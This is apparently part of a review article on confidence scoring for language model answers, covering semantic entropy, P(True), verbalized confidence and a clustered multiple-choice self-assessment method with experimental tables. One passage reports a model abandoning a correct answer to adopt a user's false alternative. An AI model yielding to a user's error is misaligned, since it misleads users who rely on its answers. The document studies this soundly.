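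A looser rule makes the clusters depend on the order of the answers. If "France" comes first, "Paris" and "Lyon" can both join it, putting two incompatible answers in one cluster. If "Paris" comes first, "France" joins it and "Lyon" stays separate. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can matter even under the strict test, since the NLI model sometimes classifies pairs as equivalent when they aren't quite, but they noticed no problem in practice.

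Dates raise the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Clustering separated the year from the full date, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged a correct answer as a likely invention. Treating a missing day or month as a match would fix this case. However, Chejarla (2026) notes in *Anchor and Check* that "2000" would then match both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. Whether a year is precise enough depends on what the user needs the date for.

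A refusal doesn't answer the question, but a program still has to handle it. If five of six samples refuse and the sixth says "Paris", counting the refusals as a cluster gives a semantic entropy of 0.45, which would normally indicate fairly low uncertainty. Matta and colleagues leave refusals out, which under their formula would give "Paris" a confidence of 1, because it agrees with every remaining sample. Dividing by all six samples instead would give 0.17. For GPT-4's answers, Farquhar and colleagues set uncertainty to its maximum if more than half contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". That seems the safest of these choices for someone deciding whether to check an answer.

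Specialists may also disagree about whether two answers are the same. *Calibrated?* (2026) describes a prompt for medical questions that tells a language model to group answers recommending the same drug or drug class and to separate those recommending different drugs. These instructions conflict when two answers recommend different drugs from the same class. The paper accepts that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction, and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. A reasonable grouping may be enough for measuring the spread of answers, but the confidence score for a particular drug can change a great deal with the grouping.

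### Splitting one meaning and merging two

Clustering can wrongly split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers with different meanings. The table shows how each error affects the six Eiffel Tower answers. The confidence columns give the self-consistency of the answers "Paris" and "Rome".

| Clusters | Semantic entropy (nats) | Confidence in "Paris" | Confidence in "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
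| Correct: three Paris, two Rome, one Berlin | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One of the longer Paris answers split off | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Every string separate | 1.79 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rome merged with Paris | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Splitting equivalent answers makes the model look less certain than its samples indicate, and may lead a user to check an answer needlessly. Merging different answers is probably more dangerous, because a false answer can be credited with samples that gave the true one. In the last row, "Rome" has a confidence of 0.83 although only two of the six samples named it. Splitting also raises semantic entropy, while small samples lower it, so a plausible value may result from two errors that cancel.

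Kuhn and colleagues measured how often these errors occur by labelling 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand. The two-way test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) later audited a larger NLI model and reported a clustering accuracy of 94%. Most of the errors put wordy refusals that all meant "I don't know" into separate clusters.

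Even with 93% accuracy per comparison, a question that needs nine comparisons would have all of them right only about half the time if errors were independent. The real figure is likely to be higher, since many samples repeat each other word for word and errors concentrate on the difficult pairs.

For very short answers, clustering by entailment may not be worth the trouble. Chejarla compared it with a simple rule that ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and then requires an exact match. On two sets of short-answer questions, replacing the simple rule with a small NLI model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. Of 200 pairs checked that the NLI model had merged, 8% were clearly merged wrongly. Chejarla tested only one NLI model and doesn't claim that the result is general. But the result suggests that differences in wording, such as "It's Paris" instead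 of "Paris", are a smaller problem when the prompt makes the model answer in a word or two.

### Longer answers

Longer answers are less likely to mean exactly the same thing. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters, using Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. If each of ten answers is in its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10 (about 2.30 nats) for every question, so it can't distinguish between questions. The version that uses token probabilities still varies, but it becomes ordinary entropy over strings and loses the benefit of clustering.

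Their alternative adds up the similarities between all pairs of answers without forming clusters, so two sentences that mostly agree count as closer than two that have nothing in common. Its AUROC on the SQuAD questions was about 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's. It also did better on summaries and translations, where even a crude measure of word overlap between outputs beat semantic entropy.

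Part of the weakness may come from the NLI model rather than from entropy itself. Farquhar and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families on sentence-length answers, using GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgements agreed well with people's. A better entailment model can recognise more paraphrases, but two paragraphs that agree on four facts and differ on a fifth still aren't equivalent.

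## Asking a model to judge its own answer

Sampling-based measures use a language model only to produce answers, which an NLI model or a counting rule then compares. But the language model can also answer questions about its own answers. Researchers have used this in two main ways. One is to read the probability that an answer is correct from the model's token probabilities, and the other is to ask the model to write that probability as text.

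### P(True) and verbalized confidence

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a single proposed answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a prompt of this form:

> Question: What is the capital of Australia?
> Proposed answer: Sydney
> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

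A program reads the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Suppose they are 0.14 and 0.56, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens. P(True) is then 0.14, or 0.14/(0.14 + 0.56) = 0.20 if the program rescales the two options to add up to 1. Both versions appear in the literature, so P(True) figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

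Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes. A typical prompt is:

> What is the capital of Australia? Give your answer, followed by the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is correct.

If the reply is "Sydney, 90%", the score is 0.9. The model generates the 90 as text, so it might have given "90" a probability of 0.40 and "60" a probability of 0.35, and the score would still be 0.9. A variant called Top-K prompts the model for the K most likely answers with a probability for each, and an answer missing from the list scores 0.

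Verbalized confidence works with any model that returns text, but the numbers are often unreliable. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, found that ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were nearly always above 90. Models can also be underconfident. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on trivia questions averaged 0.28, although it got 59% of them right.

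P(True) usually ranks answers better than verbalized confidence does. On those trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.852, against 0.564. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a smaller difference averaged over eleven models: 0.73 against 0.64 on one set of short factual questions and 0.80 against 0.66 on another.

### What base models could do in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. They first found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labeled the options with letters so that each option corresponded to a single token. Without the letters, a model would split probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer.

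They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming tasks and a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. P(True) was less well calibrated, and with no worked examples in the prompt it mostly stayed near 0.5 whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones, so the models had most of their ability to tell right from wrong without examples.

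Showing the model other samples also helped. The prompt listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" and then asked whether a particular one was true, so the model still judged one answer at a time. Its judgments improved significantly on short-answer tasks, but less on programs and written-out mathematical solutions.

In a third experiment, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in existing multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty worked examples didn't fix this.

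Replacing the last option with "none of the above" penalizes a model's reluctance to choose it more than adding it as an extra option does. Wherever the last option had been correct, "none of the above" became the right answer, so a model that avoided it got the question wrong. When "none of the above" is added, any true answer stays on the list, and the model needs the extra option only when all the others are false. Reluctance to choose it does the most harm in those cases, because the probability goes to a false answer. These models are now more than four years old, and newer ones may be less reluctant.

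### Is judging easier than answering?

Self-assessment assumes that a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. Kadavath and colleagues thought their results fitted the common intuition that checking is easier than solving. The intuition holds for many puzzles because the answer can be checked directly. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by reading along its rows and columns, but there is no similar way to check an answer about someone's birthday.

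Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore studied facts separately. They liken answering a question to recalling a name, and judging an answer to picking the name from a list. Judging also requires only a yes or no, whereas answering requires a whole sequence of correct tokens.

To control what the models had read, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

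The same gap appears in a large commercial model. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, half of which are correct, the answers it accepted would be right 87% of the time:

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.87

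In practice the figure is probably lower, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, while a model's own wrong answers are ones it already finds plausible. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect when answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Davidson and colleagues found something similar with pop charts. When asked whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week, models were worse at rejecting the song that held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

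Judging helps only when a model is moderately familiar with a fact. Models could both produce and recognise well-documented facts such as recent share prices, but could do neither with old lottery numbers. The title of Kalai's dissertation is probably more like the lottery numbers, so a model that invents a title may be no better at judging it. Making the models reason for longer didn't noticeably improve their judgments overall, though it made the GPT models more likely to accept any proposed answer, right or wrong.

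Another experiment shows a weakness of judging answers one at a time. Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact and then trained them on a changed version of it. The models began to give the new answer, but they accepted both the old and the new answer when asked about each separately. P(True) can be high for two contradictory answers because nothing makes the two probabilities add up to 1. In a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the options must add up to 1, which is one argument for having the model compare answers.

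### Changes in wording and in conversation

A confidence score should change when the answer changes, but not when only the wording does. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on both criteria. They tried ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores wherever the model's answers had the same meaning. On the two question sets mentioned above, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.05 to 0.07 for P(True) and only 0.01 to 0.02 for verbalized confidence.

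The steadiness of verbalized confidence counts for less because the stated percentage also hardly changed with the answer. It seems to depend more on the question. Xia and colleagues measured how much the scores differed between a model's most common and rarest answers, beyond how much they differed among rewordings of the most common one. This extra difference was 0.18 on one set and 0.25 on the other for P(True), among the largest of all the methods, but 0.03 and 0.07 for verbalized confidence.

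The usual measures can miss this fault. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on the difficulty of each question, not on the answer. It had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. A method can therefore do well on a benchmark just by recognising hard questions.

Tran measured how the scores change when the user replies. In 200 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, asking again or telling the model that it was right changed P(True) by less than 0.01 on average. Verbalized confidence fell by 0.10 in both cases, even though a user's agreement gives little reason for doubt.

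When the user called the answer wrong and supplied a false alternative, P(True) fell by 0.26 on average. It fell by 0.845 when the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so it averaged at most 0.155 afterwards. In those cases the model adopted the user's error in its reply but still gave it a low probability of being true. P(True) ranked answers as well after the challenge as before it, with an AUROC of 0.862. These figures come from one fairly small model, although on four others P(True) also barely moved when the user simply asked again.

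### Turning samples into lettered options

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, came closest to the later method of Cao and colleagues. They wanted to use a model's good calibration on lettered options for questions that come without options, so they had the model write the options. They sampled four answers to each question at a temperature of 1, removed duplicates, labelled the rest A, B, C and so on, and asked the model for the letter of the best one. The option with the highest probability became the model's answer. Ren and colleagues identified three difficulties with using that probability as the confidence score.

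The first is position bias, where an answer's probability can depend on whether it is listed as option A or option C. Averaging over every order removes the bias, but four options have 24 orders and each needs its own prompt. Averaging changed the AUROC on their main test only from 0.532 to 0.521, so they kept the original order.

A second problem is that several options may be true. In an exam only one option is right, but a model asked to name a French city might sample Paris, Lyon and Marseille. If it then splits its probability equally among them, each scores only 0.33 and looks doubtful, even though all three are correct. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because the answers are different.

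The third difficulty is the opposite case, where no option is true. If the model divides all its probability among three invented dissertation titles, at least one must score 0.33 or more, and a title that merely sounds better than the others can score much higher. Ren and colleagues therefore added "None of the above" as an option.

They tested several scores with Google's PaLM-2 Large on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and on summaries of Reddit posts. Other trained models graded the outputs.

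| Confidence score | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer text | 0.398 | 0.498 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.532 | 0.467 |
| Low probability of "None of the above" | 0.726 | 0.495 |
| Probability of "Yes" for a single answer | 0.738 | 0.523 |
| The same, with the other candidates shown | 0.688 | 0.552 |
| Choose by option, then score by "Yes" | 0.738 | 0.522 |
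| The same, minus the probability of "None of the above" | 0.753 | 0.521 |

On TruthfulQA, scoring answers by the probability of the chosen option gives an AUROC of 0.532. Ren and colleagues got 0.726 by adding "None of the above" and ranking answers only by how little probability the model gave it. This shows that the extra option carries useful information about whether any of the answers is right. But because the score changed too, it doesn't show that the chosen option's own probability, which Cao and colleagues rely on, becomes a good score once the extra option is there.

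Judging each answer on its own did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.738. The prompt resembled P(True), but asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so the model could say "No" for reasons other than falsehood. Showing the other candidates lowered the AUROC to 0.688, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that other samples helped. On questions built around misconceptions, the other samples may repeat the same mistake and make it look better supported. With the summaries, showing the other candidates helped a little.

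The gains didn't extend far beyond this model and dataset. On the summaries, every score was close to guessing, perhaps partly because the model that graded the summaries agreed with human ratings only 71% of the time. With GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the chosen option and the single judgment both had AUROCs of about 0.48. Ren and colleagues couldn't test "None of the above" there because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

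### Comparing scores across questions

Ren and colleagues concluded that an option's probability is good for choosing among answers to one question but bad for comparing answers to different questions. They argue that an answer's score should depend only on the question and that answer, but an option's probability also depends on the other options on the list.

For example, suppose an answer has a logit of 2 and the two other options have logits of 0. Its softmax probability is e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79. If one of the others also has a logit of 2, that probability falls to e²/(2e² + 1), or about 0.47. A user who accepts answers above 0.5 would accept it in the first case and reject it in the second, although its own logit hasn't changed.

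Their solution was to use the lettered question only to select an answer, throw away its probability, and judge the selected answer separately. The final score is

score = P("Yes" for the selected answer) − P("None of the above")

This gave the highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, 0.753. The score ranges from −1 to 1, so it isn't a probability and would need rescaling before users see it.

The objection also applies to Cao and colleagues, because they use the option's probability to compare answers across thousands of questions. How serious it is depends on whether the options can be true together. If the two answers with a logit of 2 are Paris and Lyon, each given as an example of a French city, both are correct and the fall from 0.79 to 0.47 is an error. But if the question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra and Sydney, only one can be correct, so a high logit for one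 is a reason to doubt the other, and the score should reflect that.

Cao and colleagues merge compatible answers and add "None of the above" as an option, which should remove much of the problem. Some of it remains because the competing answers are sampled randomly, so a second set of samples could contain a different wrong answer and give the same greedy answer a different score.

### Two other relatives

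Cao and colleagues name two further methods as close to theirs. BSDetector, by Chen and Mueller, combines agreement among samples with the model's judgment of its answer:

confidence = 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-reflection

For consistency, the program samples five more answers with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. It compares each with the original answer, mostly by the NLI model's probability that the two don't contradict each other and partly by whether they match exactly. For self-reflection, the program asks the model whether the answer is correct (scored 1), incorrect (0) or "I am not sure" (0.5), then asks again whether it is really sure, and averages the two scores. If consistency is 0.6 and the replies are "correct" and "not sure", self-reflection is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.645.

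The method needs only text, so it works with models whose probabilities aren't available. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.655 for self-reflection alone and 0.689 for a simpler measure of agreement. Some of the gain over that simpler measure comes from the reasoning prompt, since removing it lowered the figure to 0.792. Chen and Mueller combine the two parts because a model may repeat the same nonsense in every sample and still rate it as doubtful when asked. But the weights are fixed, so if all five samples agree, consistency alone contributes up to 0.7 to the score even when the model calls its answer incorrect both times.

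Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, try to reduce models' overconfidence in their own answers. They first have the model write a justification of why each possible answer might be correct. They then give it all the justifications in a second prompt and ask for the most likely answers with a probability for each, as in the Top-K form of verbalized confidence.

With GPT-3.5, this gave a higher AUROC than P(True) on all six of Li and colleagues' datasets, which covered review sentiment, entailment between sentences and common-sense questions. On film reviews, averaging over shuffled orders of the justifications gave an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.759 for a fixed order. This effect was much larger than the one Ren and colleagues found for lettered options. With another model, GLM-4, the method did worse on the common-sense questions than agreement among sampled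 chains of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.725 against 0.831.

All six datasets supply the possible answers in advance, such as "positive" and "negative" for a review. For open questions, which have no such list, Li and colleagues suggest retrieving candidate answers or having another model predict them. Cao and colleagues instead build the list by clustering the model's own sampled answers. They also take the score from a single judgment, whereas BSDetector needs weights to combine two.

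## Clustered self-assessment step by step

Cao and colleagues score an answer in two rounds. In the first, the language model answers the question several times. A natural language inference (NLI) model then checks which answers are compatible, and a program merges those so that each option is a different candidate. In the second round, the language model chooses among these options, which all come from its own answers.

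### The procedure

1. The model produces its greedy answer. This is the answer the user sees and the one the method scores.
2. The model answers the same question 2 to 16 more times, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Most of the experiments use eight further samples.
3. A program sorts the answers into clusters with the help of the NLI model. It begins with the greedy answer, which becomes the representative of the first cluster. Each later answer joins the first cluster whose representative it is compatible with, or starts a new cluster.
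4. The program writes a multiple-choice question with one option per cluster and adds "None of the above" at the end.
5. The same model reads this question, and the program looks up the probability of each possible next token. The probability of the greedy answer's letter, normally A, is the confidence score.

Two cut-offs exclude improbable tokens from the samples. The program draws each token only from the 32 most probable, and among those only from the smallest group that holds 95% of the probability.

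Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts use worked examples to show them what to do. The TriviaQA prompt opens with one example, the question of what a bothy is in Scotland, with the answer "House". The prompt for Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, opens with five. The examples lead the model to answer in a few words, which makes the answers easier to compare.

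The multiple-choice prompt first tells the model to select the one correct answer, or the last option if none is correct. For the six Eiffel Tower answers, with "Paris" as the greedy answer, it would continue like this:

> Question: Where is the Eiffel Tower?
> Choices:
> (A) Paris
> (B) Rome
> (C) Berlin
> (D) None of the above
> Answer: The answer is (

The open bracket at the end makes a letter the natural next token, even for a base model.

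The method never replaces the greedy answer. If that answer had been "Rome" and the model had preferred "Paris" in the second round, the user would still see "Rome", but with a low score. Every option gets a probability, so a developer could show the most probable one instead. Cao and colleagues evaluate only the score of the greedy answer.

### From logits to a score

The score is the softmax probability of the greedy answer's letter:

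score = exp(z_A) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Here z_A is the logit of the token "A", and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, not just the letters on the list. The options' probabilities therefore add up to slightly less than 1. If 10% of the probability went to tokens that aren't option letters, every score would be 10% lower than if the program had rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 1. So a low score can mean that the model isn't following the format, although the open bracket probably keeps this effect small.

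Suppose the logits for A to D are 5, 3, 2 and 2.5, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The first column of figures below gives the resulting probabilities. The next column uses the same logits but lists the three Paris answers separately, each with a logit of 5. In the last column, every sampled answer is Paris.

| Option | Clustered | "Paris" split over three options | All samples agree |
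|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| It's in Paris | – | 0.31 | – |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | – | 0.31 | – |
| Rome | 0.11 | 0.04 | – |
| Berlin | 0.04 | 0.02 | – |
| None of the above | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Splitting "Paris" into separate options for each wording cuts its score from 0.79 to 0.31, although the model's confidence in the tower's location has not dropped. A user who accepts only answers that score above 0.5 would reject this correct answer. The size of the drop depends on how many wordings the samples contain, so a true answer that the model phrases in three ways could score lower than a false answer that it always phrases the same way.

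When all the samples agree, the only options are the greedy answer and "None of the above". The model then judges a single answer, much as in P(True), with no other answer to compare it with. In the example, the score rises to 0.92 only because Rome and Berlin are no longer options.

Unlike self-consistency, the score doesn't depend directly on how often each answer came up. Three of the six answers name Paris, so its self-consistency is 0.50, but the multiple-choice question doesn't include these counts. It lists each city once, although Rome came up twice and Berlin only once. Sampling determines which candidates are on the list, and the model then assigns each one a probability in a second judgment.

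### Which answers merge

Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers only if each entails the other. Cao and colleagues follow their procedure but loosen the test, merging two answers unless the NLI model returns a "contradiction" label in either direction. Two answers can therefore be merged even if both labels are "neutral", meaning that neither answer follows from the other. The table compares this rule with mutual entailment and the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used in one experiment.

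| Labels in the two directions | Mutual entailment | One entailment, no contradiction | Clustered self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| Entailment, neutral | Separate | Merge | Merge |
| Neutral, neutral | Separate | Separate | Merge |
| Entailment, contradiction | Separate | Separate | Unclear |
| Neutral, contradiction | Separate | Separate | Separate |
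| Contradiction, contradiction | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The published rule is unclear about pairs with one entailment and one contradiction. It merges two answers if neither direction is labeled a contradiction, or if the pair has "at least one entailment label in both directions". If the quoted phrase means entailment both ways, it adds nothing, because such a pair has no contradiction. If it means entailment in at least one direction, these mixed pairs also merge. The code promised in the paper would settle the question. The case is probably rare, since an answer that follows from another shouldn't also contradict it.

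Accepting entailment in one direction makes sense because, as *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues, two answers can both give the information the question asks for even if one contains more detail. The paper therefore scores each pair by the direction with the stronger entailment. Under that rule, "France" and "Paris" would go in the same cluster, as they do under Cao and colleagues' rule.

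Merging neutral pairs is harder to defend in general, because "neutral" can also describe two unrelated answers. In Lin and colleagues' plague of Athens example, few of the answers contradicted each other, so many alternatives to the greedy answer would merge with it and disappear from the list. Answers that place the same tower in different cities are much easier to recognise as contradictory.

The rule is useful for a multiple-choice question, though, because an answer starts a new cluster only if it fails the test against every earlier representative. Any two representatives must therefore have at least one contradiction between them. In Cao and colleagues' illustration, each option shows the first answer in its cluster. If the NLI model labels the pairs correctly, no two options can both be true. This matches the assumption in the prompt, which asks for the one correct answer.

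The looser rule may also compensate for NLI models' tendency to give low similarity scores to correct answers of very different lengths. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested pairs of such answers, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. The NLI model gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. Requiring mutual entailment would put the answers in many of these pairs into separate clusters, but Cao and colleagues still merge a pair if the NLI model calls it neutral rather than contradictory.

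### What clustering and sampling contribute

In an ablation experiment, Cao and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see how much each matters. Without clustering, each sampled answer becomes a separate option. Without sampling, only the greedy answer is left, and they treat the method as reducing to P(True). The table gives the AUROC for four of their seven models, with eight samples in addition to the greedy answer wherever sampling is used.

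| Model and questions | Full method | Without clustering | Without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.927 | 0.903 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.886 |
| Gemma-3-12B, TriviaQA | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.846 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Natural Questions | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
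| Qwen3-14B, Natural Questions | 0.853 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Natural Questions | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.609 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, an unclustered list of answers gives worse results than P(True), which uses no list. On Natural Questions, its AUROC is 0.741 with the list and 0.785 with P(True). The list also does worse than P(True) for both Qwen3 models on Natural Questions. It does better in the other ten of the fourteen combinations of model and question set, by the widest margins with the two Gemma models, whose P(True) scores are poor.

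Repeated answers probably explain much of the damage. Cao and colleagues use the raw samples as options and don't mention removing duplicates. If a confident model gives the same answer nine times, the list contains nine equivalent options. Dividing the probability equally among them would leave the greedy answer with about 0.11, so the model's most confident answers would get some of the lowest scores. The AUROCs are well above 0.5, so the models evidently don't divide it that evenly. They may favour the first of several equivalent options, which is the greedy answer.

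The ablation without sampling changes the question as well as the number of samples. Its figures are the same as those for the P(True) baseline, which uses the model's judgment of whether an answer is true. The full method never uses that question. When all the samples agree, the model chooses between the answer and "None of the above", and the ablation doesn't test that choice. No ablation removes "None of the above" either, even though Ren and colleagues found that this option provided much of the useful information in their version.

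### Grouping answers by embeddings

A further experiment fills part of this gap. Cao and colleagues replaced the NLI model with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They tried an embedding model from OpenAI, an open one called MPNet, and the language model's own hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. They merged answers whose similarity exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

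The NLI model did better than the embedding models in nearly every case. For Qwen2.5-32B, the best embedding result was 0.936 on TriviaQA, close to the NLI model's 0.940, but on Natural Questions it was 0.833 against 0.850. The best threshold for that model was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on Natural Questions, so a developer would have to tune it for each kind of question. The only exception was MPNet, which beat the NLI model by 0.002 with Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA.

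Cao and colleagues also used k-means, an algorithm that sorts answers into a number of clusters chosen in advance. K-means suits the task badly because some questions produce one distinct answer and others produce five. With two, three or four clusters, Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.720 to 0.734 on Natural Questions, slightly worse than without clustering.

The hidden states of the two Gemma models gave identical results at all four thresholds, probably because every pair of answers had a similarity above 0.8 and all the answers merged into one option. If so, the model was choosing only between the greedy answer and "None of the above". The Qwen models' answers also seem to merge almost completely at the lowest threshold, since all three kinds of embedding give almost the same AUROC there. The middle column below uses the hidden-state results at a threshold of 0.2 as an estimate for this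 two-option question.

| Model and questions | P(True) | Greedy answer or "None of the above" (estimate) | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Natural Questions | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.850 |
| Gemma-3-12B, TriviaQA | 0.737 | 0.879 | 0.930 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Natural Questions | 0.609 | 0.808 | 0.843 |

On this reading, about 60% to 85% of the improvement over P(True) comes from asking the question differently, and the rest comes from showing the model its other answers. Cao and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and confirming it would require testing the two-option question directly. The estimate suggests that the ablation without sampling overstates the importance of the sampled alternatives.

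It also suggests that merging too much does less harm than merging too little, which favours the loose merging rule. In eleven of the fourteen combinations, treating all the answers as one gave a higher AUROC than keeping every answer separate. A wrong merger removes a competing answer from the list, whereas in self-consistency it gives a false answer extra votes.

Cao and colleagues hope future versions will cluster answers using the language model's own internal representations, which would make the NLI model unnecessary. But the hidden states they tried, from the middle layer at the second-to-last token, were mostly worse than the other embeddings. Hoche and colleagues offer an explanation in their finding that contradictory sentences with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", had an average similarity of 0.87 in a model's internal representations.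 General-purpose embeddings had a similar problem, averaging 0.91 for answers that differed only in the key fact.

The problem may lie more in these particular embeddings and thresholds than in the approach. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic clusters with a person's groupings, and an embedding method matched the person's about as well as two-way entailment. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for the purpose, using pairs of correct answers as examples of agreement and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer as examples of disagreement. The encoder improved existing measures such as semantic entropy in 120 of 126 comparisons. They didn't test it on multiple-choice options, but it seems a natural replacement for the NLI model in that setting.

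### Option order, temperature and NLI model

The greedy answer is always option A, so a model that favours the first option would favour the answer being assessed. Cao and colleagues tested for this bias by reversing or shuffling the options. On TriviaQA, no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. On Natural Questions, reversing the order lowered AUROC from 0.821 to 0.797 for Gemma-3-27B and from 0.843 to 0.822 for Gemma-3-12B, while Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 0.850 to 0.852.

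These results don't rule out a strong preference for A. Suppose a model adds 1 to the logit of A in every question. A score of 0.79 then becomes 0.91, and 0.50 becomes 0.73. The scores become overconfident but keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same. When the list is reversed, the greedy answer's letter depends on the number of clusters, so the preference affects some questions more than others. The AUROC changes only because of this uneven effect. Comparing Brier scores across different orders would detect the overconfidence, but Cao and colleagues report only AUROC for this test.

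Temperature makes little difference. At temperatures between 0.25 and 1.0, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.934 to 0.940 on TriviaQA and from 0.837 to 0.850 on Natural Questions. The widest range for any model was 0.017. A higher temperature mainly adds unlikely answers to the list, and the model can give them little probability when choosing among the answers.

Larger NLI models didn't help much either. Two bigger versions of DeBERTa changed the AUROC by at most 0.001 on TriviaQA and 0.007 on Natural Questions. But all three versions learned from the same collection of labelled sentence pairs, so they may have the same weaknesses. Hoche and colleagues point out that people wrote these pairs in complete, well-formed sentences, whereas a language model often answers with a single name.

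### Computing cost

With eight further samples, the language model makes ten calls: nine to write the answers and one to answer the multiple-choice question, which takes only one token. The number of NLI runs depends on how much the answers differ, because the method compares each new answer, in both directions, only with the representatives found so far. In the table, the lower figure applies when all the answers agree and the higher one when they all differ. The AUROCs are for Qwen2.5-32B.

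| Further samples | Calls to the language model | Runs of the NLI model | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 0.933 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 to 20 | 0.937 | 0.843 |
| 8 | 10 | 16 to 72 | 0.940 | 0.850 |
| 16 | 18 | 32 to 272 | 0.941 | 0.851 |

Going from two samples to sixteen takes more than four times as many calls and raises the AUROC by only about 0.01, so two to four samples seem enough for most uses. A developer who can't draw any samples beyond the answer itself could still get an AUROC of about 0.92 on TriviaQA with two calls, if the estimate for the two-option question is right. The first call generates the answer, and the second has the model choose between that answer and "None of the above".

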